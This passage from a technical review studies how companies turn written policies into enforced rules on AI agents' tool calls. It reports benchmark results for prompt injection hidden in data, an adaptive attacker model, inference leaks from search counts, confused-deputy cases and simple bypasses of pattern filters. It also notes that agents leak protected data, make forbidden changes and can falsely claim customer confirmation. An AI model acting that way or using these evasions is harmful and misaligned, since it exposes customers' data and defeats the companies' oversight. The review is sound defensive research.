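In a separate comparison, 14 people judged which system's policies handled particular requests better, and they chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. The group hasn't yet evaluated AutoCedar with people approving the target, which is the step most likely to catch a misreading.

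The results in Zhou and colleagues look much worse. They gave models 375 written requirements with schemas and allowed one attempt at each:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Meets the whole target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 99.7% | 48.0% |

The leading models rarely wrote invalid Cedar, so the validator would have accepted nearly all of their wrong policies. The two small open models improved after training on about 5,400 examples, mostly from learning to imitate correct policies. A second stage, which trained the models on the verifier's feedback on their own drafts, added 4.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

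The correct answers are less certain here than in the AutoCedar test. The group again began with structured specifications, but GPT-5.5 wrote the prose, and AutoCedar used GPT-5.5 to build the targets from that prose. People and a language model reviewed only a sample, so some policies marked wrong may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

GPT-5.5's results hint at this. It wrote valid Cedar less often than the two newer models, but 46% of its valid policies met the target, compared with 34% for GPT-6 Astra and 31% for Claude Opus 5. It may have had an advantage because it had written the prose and helped build the targets. Zhou and colleagues left it out of their main comparison for this reason, and they acknowledge that their trained models may have partly learned GPT-5.5's way of reading ambiguous requirements.

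Learning a particular reading could help within one company. The group also created a fictional organization with a fixed schema and six actions. With only general training, the smaller model met the target in 7.8% of new cases. After training on 1,024 of the organization's own cases, it met the target in 94.9%. A retailer could train a model the same way to interpret "manager" consistently, but it would first need about a thousand examples that someone had interpreted correctly.

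The models' mistakes tended to allow too much. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excess permission and 20.3% of the checks for missing permission. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 39.6% and 12.4%.

In one of the scenarios, finance managers can issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the request comes from the corporate network. A natural draft uses one permit policy for approved invoices and another for the network exception. Let m mean that the user is a finance manager, h that it is during business hours, v that the invoice is approved, and c that the request comes from the corporate network:

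```
intended:   m  ∧  h  ∧  (v ∨ c)
draft:      (m ∧ h ∧ v)  ∨  (m ∧ c)
```

The second policy leaves out h, so a manager on the corporate network can issue payments at midnight. Each policy applies to some requests and neither makes the other redundant, so the general checks find nothing wrong. A ceiling that rules out payments outside business hours would expose the mistake.

### Trying translated rules on agents

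Some mistakes appear only when the rules are applied to an agent's actual tool calls. Mondl and colleagues tested their policies on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used an 88-rule policy that another research team had drafted with GPT-5.2 and expanded through a hazard analysis. That team had written controls by hand for only 23 of the 88 rules.

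Sondera's policies blocked many runs that the hand-written controls had let through. The paper interprets this as broader coverage of the 88 rules, but its detailed figures also allow a less favourable reading:

| Recorded runs that tried to change a record | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 253 of 259 |
| Tasks designed to provoke violations | 99 of 99 |

A policy that forbade all changes would score slightly higher. We can't tell from these numbers whether the translation is accurate, because there is no reference for which changes are legitimate. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. An agent recorded without those rules had little reason to do either, though a live agent might have complied after a denial. A language model had also copied some of the Cedar rules from the other team's program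 code instead of deriving them from the prose policy.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested live agents. Their system, from the company Corners, uses its own simple rule format instead of Cedar and has no solver. People first prepare a fixed list of conditions that the rules can use, such as whether the user has confirmed an action. A language model then matches sentences in the written policy to these conditions and to the agent's tools. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in a majority of attempts. An ordinary program then checks that each rule can work.

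The main tests used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and an online retailer. Both domains come with written policies that the benchmark's authors had prepared independently of this study. The agent was Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, and the same model translated the rules:

| | No rules enforced | Translated rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
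| Retailer: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retailer: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The first two rows count tool calls that change data. The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, although the airline agent became significantly more reliable when it had to succeed at the same task two, three or four times. It also made 116 changes with the rules in place, compared with 353 without them. On the airline tasks, the translated rules did at least as well as 16 rules the researchers wrote by hand.

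Yu and colleagues also used those hand-written rules, plus 11 more for the retailer, to judge which tool calls broke the policy. To check the rules, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 tool calls separately. It agreed with the rules only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. The researchers examined 77 disagreements about clauses that the rules were supposed to cover, and attributed 30 to mistakes by Claude and 43 to different interpretations of the policy.

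In 24 cases, it was unclear whether a customer's single "yes" covered several changes that the agent had announced together. The hand-written rules required a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the airline agent broke the policy in 36.8% of its changes without enforcement, rather than 66.3%. The translated rules still reduced this to 2.6%, so they help under either interpretation, though the size of the benefit depends on which one is used.

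The same study used the AgentDojo benchmark to test attacks hidden in data the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one for each of its four domains. They revised the banking policy after seeing it interfere with ordinary tasks. In banking, enforcement reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero and the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. In a workplace chat application, the attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the completion rate fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many ordinary chat tasks require the agent to contact people or channels it finds while reading, and the rules allowed only targets the user had named.

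### Errors that survive the checks

The checks in NOMOS removed or repaired rules that could never have worked, which made up 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer. For example, one candidate rule, translated from the retailer's instruction to authenticate customers, blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step.

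Cedar's usual checks would probably miss this deadlock. If `authenticated` is an attribute, the solver can set it to true and find requests that the policy allows. The deadlock becomes detectable only when someone also specifies which tools can make the attribute true.

Other rules worked as software but had the wrong meaning:

| Written rule | Translated rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Don't request payment while a bill is overdue | The agent can't collect overdue bills |
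| Basic economy flights can't be modified | Block every use of the flight-update tool for these bookings | Customers can't get cabin upgrades that the policy allows |
| Create only calendar events whose title and participants the user requested | Create events if the user requested any change at all | An attacker's event enters the calendar |

None of these rules contradicts itself or uses a tool that doesn't exist. The first is the exact opposite of what its author wanted, but a solver would find nothing wrong with it.

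Yu and colleagues found the overdue-bill mistake by replaying the rule on recorded runs. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed its task with no rules in place. A successful attack revealed the calendar mistake.

The cabin mistake was harder to find because the researchers had made the same one in their hand-written rules, so the two sets agreed on that point when compared. They found the mistake only when they checked individual refusals against the policy text.

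A translation can also omit a rule. The retailer's written policy restricts which cards can receive a refund, but the translated rules left this out, as did the hand-written rules at first. When the researchers added this clause and another they had missed, the measured violation rate under the translated rules rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. The two missing clauses accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

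Automatic repairs can change the meaning too. In the chat application, one translated rule checked an argument named `recipient`, which the tools didn't have, so it never blocked anything. The system replaced the rule's condition with a broader one that covered any target the user hadn't named. This stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Some errors begin in the schema. In AutoCedar's music example, a schema might give each user a text attribute such as "band member". A member of any band could then download the album. A better schema links the album to its band and that band to its members. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect the error in the first schema, because every later check uses that schema. Similarly, a "manager" role in the retailer's schema could let the manager of the bakery department approve refunds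 on coffee machines.

### Rules that don't fit a tool call

Part of a handbook has no sensible translation into a policy on a single tool call. Zhou and colleagues excluded requirements that depend on unrecorded history or on totals across many requests. Mondl and colleagues note that Cedar can block a tool call but not something the agent merely says. The retailer could therefore sort its handbook before translating it:

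| Handbook sentence | Where it could go |
|---|---|
| Refunds over $500 need a manager's approval | A Cedar policy, if the order records the approval |
| A customer can receive at most $500 a day | A policy that reads a total supplied by the refund service |
| Explain why a refund was refused | The system prompt, because no tool call shows whether the agent explained |
| Make exceptions for customers in real hardship | A supervisor, because no attribute reliably measures hardship |

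A translation system should report every sentence it leaves out, or the retailer may assume that the whole handbook is being enforced. In τ²-bench, NOMOS produced candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retailer's 12.

Linking each policy to the sentence it came from also helps. AutoCedar does this, so if the retailer decides that "manager" means the manager of the order's own department, only the pieces that depend on that sentence need another review. The system then checks the new policy against the whole revised target, in case the change has affected something else.

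AWS's Greenlight service is meant to draft rules from a company's documents and logs, and to show which recorded calls a proposed change would block. This is a product description and doesn't measure how accurately the service translates rules. Showing the blocked calls could catch mistakes like the overdue-bill rule, since a long list of blocked payment requests would be hard to overlook, but someone would still have to decide which of those calls the company wanted to block. Logs are also a risky source for new rules because they record what employees and agents did, whether or not it was allowed, including any refunds over $500 that no manager approved.

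## What happens to harm and usefulness when tool calls are gated?

An enforced rule can block useful work along with harmful calls. In the workplace chat tests by Yu and colleagues, enforcement stopped the attacks but also most of the ordinary tasks. In other experiments from 2025 and 2026, enforcement reduced task completion by less, left it unchanged or even increased it. The results vary partly because the policies differ and partly because researchers count completed tasks differently.

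### A proxy that edits calls and replies

Redpanda Data, which sells software of the kind it tested, ran one large experiment with Cedar policies. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy between an agent and the systems behind its tools. Like AgentCore's gateway, the proxy evaluates policies before it forwards a call. It can also narrow the call and remove data from the reply before the model reads it.

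Cedar decides whether to allow the call, and annotations on the permit policies tell the proxy what else to do. A policy for the retailer's order service could look like this:

```
@transform("allow_with_field_strip")
@field_group("summary")
permit (principal, action == Action::"get", resource is Order);
```

If this policy matches and no forbid policy does, the proxy fetches the order but returns only the fields in the "summary" group, perhaps the order number, date and amount. Other annotations mask values, limit the number of records or hold a call for approval. If two permit policies match, the proxy applies the annotations of both. An extra permit policy can therefore remove fields from a reply, whereas in ordinary Cedar it can only allow more requests.

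The proxy uses two sets of policies. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and the builder of a particular agent can only narrow that:

| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | All | Kitchen appliances | Kitchen appliances |
| Fields | Number, amount, email | Number, amount, address | Number, amount |
| Maximum records | 500 | 100 | 100 |

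The agent's policy lists the address, but the owner's doesn't, so the proxy removes it. Millstone and colleagues prove on paper that an agent's policy can't widen the owner's limits, provided every call passes through the proxy and the agent can't choose its own identity.

Cedar's solver could check the permit and forbid policies but not the annotations, so it would treat two policies as equivalent if they differed only in the fields they return. The released proxy describes its tools in its own format instead of a Cedar schema, and the researchers ran no Cedar analysis on it.

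### Failures with and without the proxy

The team built imitations of Jira, a program for tracking software projects, and ServiceNow, which companies use for IT support. They wrote 71 tasks across 35 scenarios and ran each task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for 3,621 trials in total. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, every agent's prompt included six rules for handling data, and the agents ran both with and without the proxy.

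A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect. A program determined this from the recorded calls and replies. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, separately judged whether the agent had done the job. The last two rows below use Claude Opus 4.8's judgments:

| Outcome | No data rules | Written rules | Written rules and proxy |
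|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Useful work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules led the agents to reveal less in their answers, but protected data still reached the model in about half of the trials. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent with another model reviewing its answers still failed in 58.6% of trials, because the reviewer acts only after the agent has read the data or made the change.

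The drop from 57.6% to 0.2% gives more weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. The largest scenario has 12 tasks, while 23 scenarios have only one. With each scenario weighted equally, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). It reduced failures in 23 of the 34 scenarios with usable results and left the failure rate unchanged in the other 11.

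### Fewer completed tasks, more safe ones

Task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, while safe and useful completion rose. The first measure gives credit for doing what the user asked, even if the policy should have stopped it. The second requires the agent to complete the permitted work with the expected tool calls, cause none of the three failures and reveal no protected fact, even indirectly. For every 100 trials, the results were roughly as follows:

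| | Written rules | Written rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled, meeting the safety conditions | 22 | 59 |
| Fulfilled, but not meeting them | 57 | 2 |
| Not fulfilled | 21 | 39 |

Without the proxy, most completed tasks were unsafe. The proxy made some safe by removing protected data and stopped others from being completed. With each scenario weighted equally, safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (interval 9.5 to 35.2). The gain was 19.1 points based on the second judge's figures.

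If a customer asks the refund agent for $620 and the policy denies it, the agent fails by the first measure even though the policy worked as intended. The proxy denied the request in ten of the 71 tasks and held it for approval in two, and none of these 12 tasks counted as fulfilled. They make up 17% of the total, so they may explain most of the 18-point fall.

Agents fulfilled 71.7% of requests in the 54 tasks where the proxy altered a call or reply, and 90.0% in the five where it changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

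### Which controls helped?

The researchers also added the controls one layer at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Controls | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| Written rules only | 38.1% |
| Plus controls on calls and whole records | 46.7% |
| Plus removal of fields | 69.4% |
| Plus masking of values and limits on writes | 88.6% |
| Plus masking of sensitive patterns in text | 100.0% |

Controls on calls and whole records prevented only a small share of the failures. A policy engine that can only allow or deny a call would probably have done no better, because many tasks required a record that also contained a secret. Such an engine can enforce a refund limit, though, because that only requires blocking the call.

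Even with every control in place, four final answers across the whole experiment contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never read. The agents had worked out the addresses from information they were allowed to see. In another trial, the agent learned something about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches. The program that detected failures missed this leak, but one of the judges counted it as a disclosure.

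In twenty of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could change tactics after each reply. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with written rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the proxy. It had no information about the policies or the proxy's design, so an attacker with that information might succeed more often.

The tests covered a simplified version of Redpanda's product. They didn't cover the production version's controls on writes, the release of a held call after approval, or rules about earlier events and running totals. A fault in the imitation systems also affected 116 trials in the main comparison, but excluding those trials only reduces the estimate from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

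### When enforcement raises the success rate

Enforcement often increases the number of completed tasks on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Yu and colleagues used, partly because of how the benchmark scores refusals. Some simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids, and the agent succeeds by refusing and leaving the records as they should be. A blocked $620 refund could therefore count as a success on τ²-bench but as an unfulfilled task in Redpanda's test.

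*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) explains how a gate produces this gain. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancelling a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. In 78% of the observed failures, the records ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. Reddy and colleagues added four Python checks that compare each proposed change with the airline's records.

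With these checks, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs gave almost the same gain, but on the same 50 tasks. Nearly all the improvement came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Only 5% of another check's blocks were correct. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. The checks helped little in a retail setting where the tools already enforced their own rules. A retailer whose refund function verifies the order date, for example, may gain little from checking it again.

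*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without similar checks on three benchmarks. Mondl and colleagues later translated 88 medical rules from the same Carnegie Mellon team into Cedar.

| Setting and model | Runs that broke a rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
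| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Chance could explain both airline gains, but the other two gains were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining the broken rule helps the agent find a permitted alternative. They report a violation rate of zero with checks, but the same checks both define and block violations, so this isn't an independent measurement. The rate covers only rules that software can enforce, which they put at 74% of the rules in the three benchmarks. Most of these enforceable rules need only simple checks.

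### Guiding the agent through a procedure

A gate can stop a wrong step but doesn't ensure that the agent takes the right ones. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this with a system that turns a company's written policy into a flowchart. After each customer message, a second language model identifies how far the conversation has progressed and gives the agent the next step.

They compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier system from the same group, in which a language model checks each call that would change data. All three used GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, including its telecom tasks. Each task ran four times and counted only if all four attempts succeeded, so an agent that succeeded in three got no credit:

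| | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide raised the average rate across the three areas from 42% to 62%. The telecom gain over the unguarded agent was 42.1 points, with an interval of 31.6 to 52.6. Telecom support often requires the agent to diagnose a fault, give an instruction and check the result in a fixed order. The retail gain could easily be due to chance.

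In the airline results, checking individual calls helped the agent refuse when it had to, but didn't help it make permitted changes. PolicyGuard raised the success rate from 75.0% to 100% on tasks that required a refusal, while the rate stayed at 19.2% on tasks that required a permitted change. PolicyGuide reached 91.7% on the refusal tasks and 34.6% on the permitted-change tasks.

An agent can also skip required steps and still leave the records in the correct final state. Using a checklist of the required telecom steps, Kang and colleagues found that the unguarded agent reached the right outcome by a valid procedure in 17.5% of attempts, compared with 56.2% for PolicyGuide. This difference would matter, for example, to a company that needs proof of a customer's consent.

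PolicyGuide is an aid to the agent, not a security control. It blocks the first unauthorized change after each customer message, but an agent that immediately tries again can make the change. Simulated customers who lied about their eligibility still succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 20.0% against the unguarded agent. The second model's judgments can also vary, so a solver can't analyze them as it can a Cedar policy. PolicyGuide costs 34 to 56 cents per task, and an average retail task took 194 seconds instead of 35.

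### The cost of stopping hidden instructions

Policies that defend against instructions hidden in data tend to block more legitimate work, as they did in the workplace chat tests. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FORGE on both kinds of problem in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each call and checks this record against rules in Datalog, the language that Rego extends. On τ²-bench, it raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer.

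On AgentDojo, the benchmark for hidden instructions, the same system reduced attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. *APPA* (2026), which also tracks where data came from, reports no successful attacks in 720 attempts, with 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks completed. Comparable systems with open policies completed at least 90.0% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded.

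More precise rules can reduce the loss of usefulness. *Progent* (2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task, covering both the tools and their arguments. It cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with no significant drop in completed tasks. A simpler filter that ignored arguments did worse on both measures because it could only allow or block a whole tool. For the refund agent, such a filter could only allow refunds of any size or block them all.

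Blocking whole tools works better when a user should never have them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that models called unauthorized tools at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when they could see them, and never when a proxy hid them. The strongest written instructions still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked.

A low attack success rate may be partly due to the model ignoring the hidden instructions. *Sapien* avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent. It replays a known attack to check whether the policy would allow it, and has another model search for other harmful calls that the policy permits. This is a tougher test of the policy, but a failed search doesn't prove that the policy blocks every harmful sequence of calls.

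### Harm outside the benchmark

These experiments count broken rules, exposed data and successful attacks in test environments, not losses in a working business. A wrong $12 refund counts the same as a wrong $12,000 one if both break the same rule. The experiments also give little indication of how many honest customers a gate would turn away, because the benchmarks contain far more forbidden requests and attacks than a shop would normally see.

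The results don't separate the benefit of analyzing a policy from the benefit of enforcing it, either. To measure the benefit of analysis, researchers could take policies drafted from the same handbook, have a solver check half of them, correct the errors it finds, and compare how agents perform under both sets. A retailer could estimate its own costs more simply by running its policies in log-only mode, having staff review a sample of the refunds the policies would have denied, and adding up the value of those that customers should have received.

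## Where do policy attributes part from real-world harm?

If an honest customer and a fraudster send refund calls with the same attributes, a policy must treat them alike. Analyzing the policy can't change this, because the engine has no other information to distinguish them.

### Calls that look the same to the policy

Let A(x) be everything the policy can read about a call x, including its arguments, the user's identity, stored data and any recorded history. The decision depends only on A(x), so for any two calls x and y:

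```
A(x) = A(y)  →  decision(x) = decision(y)
```

If a harmful call and a harmless call have the same attributes, the policy treats them the same way and gets one of them wrong. A policy can therefore stop every harmful call and allow every harmless one only if no harmful call shares all its attributes with a harmless one. In that case, a rule that denies exactly the combinations of attributes that harmful calls have would be perfect, but people may not know the rule or may be unable to write it in Cedar.

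Suppose the retailer's agent sends 1,000 emails a month to a courier company's returns desk. Ten of these are leaks because they mention private details, such as a customer's medical purchases. The policy checks only the user, the tool and the recipient, which are the same for every email, so it must either permit all 1,000 or forbid them all.

A classifier that reads the text could supply another attribute. Suppose it flags 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 10% of the other emails. In this made-up case, L is the cost of a leak and c is the cost of losing a good email:

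| Rule | Leaks sent | Good emails blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 10 | 0 | 10L |
| Forbid everything | 0 | 990 | 990c |
| Forbid what the classifier flags | 1 | 99 | L + 99c |

The classifier is the cheapest option when a leak costs between 11 and 891 times as much as a lost email, but a solver can't supply either cost. If a lost email costs $2 of staff time, the range is $22 to $1,782. A leak of someone's medical details could easily cost more than $1,782, which would make the crude ban the better rule.

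### Text and code in a single argument

The body of an email is an argument of the call, so a policy can check it. With the body included, few of the 1,000 emails would have identical attributes. But Cedar can only compare text with other text or match it against a wildcard pattern. A rule that blocks text matching `*medical*` would miss "blood glucose monitor" and block a message saying the medical-supplies warehouse is closed on Monday.

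The same problem is worse when a tool accepts code. Suppose the agent has a tool named RunQuery that runs any database command, and the retailer forbids queries that match `*DELETE*`. Database commands usually work in lower case too, so `delete from orders` gets through. The rule also blocks a harmless search for orders with the note "DELETE AFTER MAY".

A better pattern would fix these two cases, but no checker can decide for every program whether running it will delete something. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can tell whether a program will finish. Rex avoids this problem by checking each operation as the script attempts it.

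### Facts that are missing or false

A customer whose coffee machine arrived cracked and a customer who dropped hers can both request a $450 refund on a recent order. The retailer's records don't show how the damage happened, so the two refund calls have the same attributes.

The missing fact is often in a tool's reply. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 tools declared the structure of their output. For the rest, a policy author who wants to restrict a field in the reply must first find out what the tool returns and describe that structure by hand.

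The model can also fill in an attribute falsely. Suppose a policy requires the refund tool's true-or-false argument, `customerConfirmed`, to be true. The model can write `true` whether or not the customer agreed. AWS points out that Cedar restricts tool inputs to allowed values even when the model produces unexpected ones. That catches a $50,000 refund that is over the limit, but not a false confirmation, because `true` is an allowed value.

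Even trusted records can be wrong about the world. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson described how businesses deal with this. Different people record the purchase order, the arrival of the goods and the invoice, and the company pays only when the records agree. The retailer could hold a refund until warehouse staff have scanned the returned machine. Customers would wait longer for their money, and somebody would have to open the box to check that the machine was inside.

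### Effects outside the retailer's systems

Sometimes the same call has a different effect because something has changed elsewhere. For example, if the courier turns its returns address into a mailing list that also reaches 40 subcontractors, they can all read the emails the retailer's agent sends there, even though the agent's calls haven't changed. The retailer can't add the list's membership to its entity store because the list belongs to another company.

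The harm a cancellation does also depends on its timing. If the agent cancels an order while staff are packing the machine, it goes back on the shelf. Ten minutes later, the machine may be on a truck, and the same cancellation would make the retailer pay for a delivery and a return. The warehouse could report each order's status, but an order could still ship in the delay between the report and the cancellation.

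### Harm built from permitted steps

Suppose a customer-service agent is allowed to change a delivery address, record a parcel as lost and send a replacement. Honest customers need all three actions. A thief who gets into a customer's account can use them in that order to have a replacement sent to his own address.

A temporal rule could block a replacement after a recent change of address, but it would also block legitimate requests from people who have just moved, whose parcels are the most likely to go missing. Their sessions contain the same three steps in the same order as the harmful ones. Adding the history to the attributes separates many harmful sequences from harmless ones, but it does not separate these two cases.

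Some combinations of tools are dangerous enough to avoid altogether. Millstone and colleagues describe the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three can leak data without an attacker, by reading a record for one task and repeating part of it in an email for another. In guidance covered by Help Net Security, AWS and SANS staff advise companies not to give all three to any one component. The retailer could have one agent read product reviews and another handle customer records, but it would then have to control what the agents pass to each other.

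### Information inferred from permitted answers

In one of Redpanda's trials, the proxy hid customers' email addresses but allowed the agent to search by them. Millstone and colleagues report that the agent searched for "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. No reply contained a hidden address, but the match counts revealed parts of the addresses.

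Researchers on statistical databases studied this problem in the 1970s. Suppose the retailer's agent may report total refunds for any group of at least ten customers, but not for an individual. An employee knows that only one customer in Leeds opened her account on 3 March, and asks two questions:

| Group | Total refunds |
|---|---|
| All customers in Leeds | $8,450 |
| Customers in Leeds who did not join on 3 March | $8,000 |

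Both groups are large enough, and subtraction shows that she received $450. This is a tracker attack. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that such attacks almost always succeed against databases whose only defense is to refuse questions about small groups.

Rounding both totals to the nearest $1,000 would give $8,000 twice and hide her refund, but make the reports less useful. Millstone and colleagues suggest less precise counts, minimum group sizes and limits that account for earlier queries, though they tested none of these. They also warn against banning every search on a hidden field, because legitimate policies use hidden fields to select which records a user may see.

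### The same action for a different reason

An employee may look up a customer's address to arrange a delivery or to find a former partner. The user, tool and record are the same in both cases. A HackerNoon post about adding Cedar to the OpenClaw agent argues that authorization must track why an agent attempts an action as well as who is behind it. Its design gives each goal a delegation that states a purpose, scope, duration and conditions.

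A policy can use a purpose only if somebody records it, and a purpose written by the model is an unverified claim. Deriving the purpose from an assigned task is more reliable. If the agent is working on a support ticket about order A-1047, the policy can permit it to read only that order. The policy then checks the scope of access instead of a stated purpose. This would stop the employee from browsing orders, but not from misusing the address on a ticket assigned to him.

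Hidden instructions create a similar problem, because a refund call looks the same whether the customer or a planted message caused it. Norm Hardy described an early version in 1988. A company let its compiler write to a system folder to store usage statistics. A user told the compiler to save output under the name of a billing file in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that folder. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's instruction.

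Recent systems try to record the cause of a call. According to Millstone and colleagues, CaMeL attaches permissions to each value as it moves between tools, and PAuth ties a call's arguments to their origin. With such a record, a policy could reject a recipient's address that came from a product review, but it would also reject a legitimate request to email the reviewer.

### Making harmful calls look different

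Most remedies either add a fact that distinguishes some harmful calls from harmless ones or remove the part of a call that the policy can't evaluate.

Suppose 800 of the 990 good emails ask the courier to collect a parcel. The retailer can build a narrower tool, RequestCollection, that takes an order number and fills in a fixed message. It can then permit that tool and forbid free-form emails to the courier. If the fixed message contains nothing private, this stops all ten leaks and blocks 190 good emails instead of 990. The retailer has to build and maintain another tool, and employees have to write the remaining 190 emails.

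**Trusted lookups.** The application can fetch a fact from the retailer's records instead of relying on the model to supply it. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an example interceptor, a small program that processes each request before the policy check. It reads the user's login token, checks which tools the user's role allows, and creates a new token that identifies the user's customer organization. Each lookup takes time and can fail.

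The service that carries out an action can also check it. In the same AWS example, a data service limits which rows and columns each user may see. A payment service could likewise use one database transaction both to check that nobody has already refunded an order and to pay the refund. The gateway can't do this reliably, because another refund might go through between its check and the payment. But putting rules in many places makes them harder to audit, and an analysis of the gateway's policies doesn't cover the rules outside it.

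Filtering can also mislead the agent. Millstone and colleagues warn that an agent may treat a filtered view as complete. It could tell a supervisor that a customer has had no other refunds when the service has hidden those refunds from the agent.

**Approval for uncertain cases.** The classifier in the email example flags 108 messages a month, 9 of which are leaks. If a supervisor checks all 108 and judges each one correctly, every harmless email goes out, and so does the one leak the classifier missed. At a minute per message, the checks take just under two hours a month.

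Eleven of every twelve flagged messages are harmless, which can cause approval fatigue. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of approvals rises. The system also must tie each approval to the exact text of the message, or the agent could get approval for one message and send another.

### A classifier's score inside a policy

Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have been able to use classifier scores from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's service for detecting harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information. The gateway can check the inputs and outputs of a tool call, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls such services "information providers", because they supply a score and leave the decision to the policy.

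With the gateway's long names shortened, a policy against emails that contain phone numbers could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(["PHONE"], [context.input.body])
    .maxConfidenceScore().greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
};
```

Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, describes how the gateway handles such a policy:

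1. The gateway stops the call, and the policy service sends the chosen field, here the body of the email, to the guardrail.
2. The guardrail returns a score from 0 to 1. It doesn't block anything itself.
3. The policy service adds the score to the evaluation, and the forbid policy matches if the score is above 0.5.

The new attribute separates some emails that previously looked the same, but the guardrail behind it detects phone numbers rather than harmful leaks. Many of the emails it flags will be harmless, because the courier needs a customer's number to arrange a collection. An email that mentions a customer's glucose monitor but no phone number gets a low score, even though it could leak health information.

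### Choosing the threshold

AWS warns that too low a threshold blocks legitimate requests, while too high a threshold may let threats through. It recommends first running the policy in log-only mode and comparing the scores with examples that people have labelled harmless or malicious. Recall (the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags) and precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) help in choosing the threshold.

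In the email example, recall is 90% but precision is only 8%, because leaks are rare. The same classifier looks much better on a test set with more leaks:

| Leaks in 1,000 emails | Leaks flagged | Good emails flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
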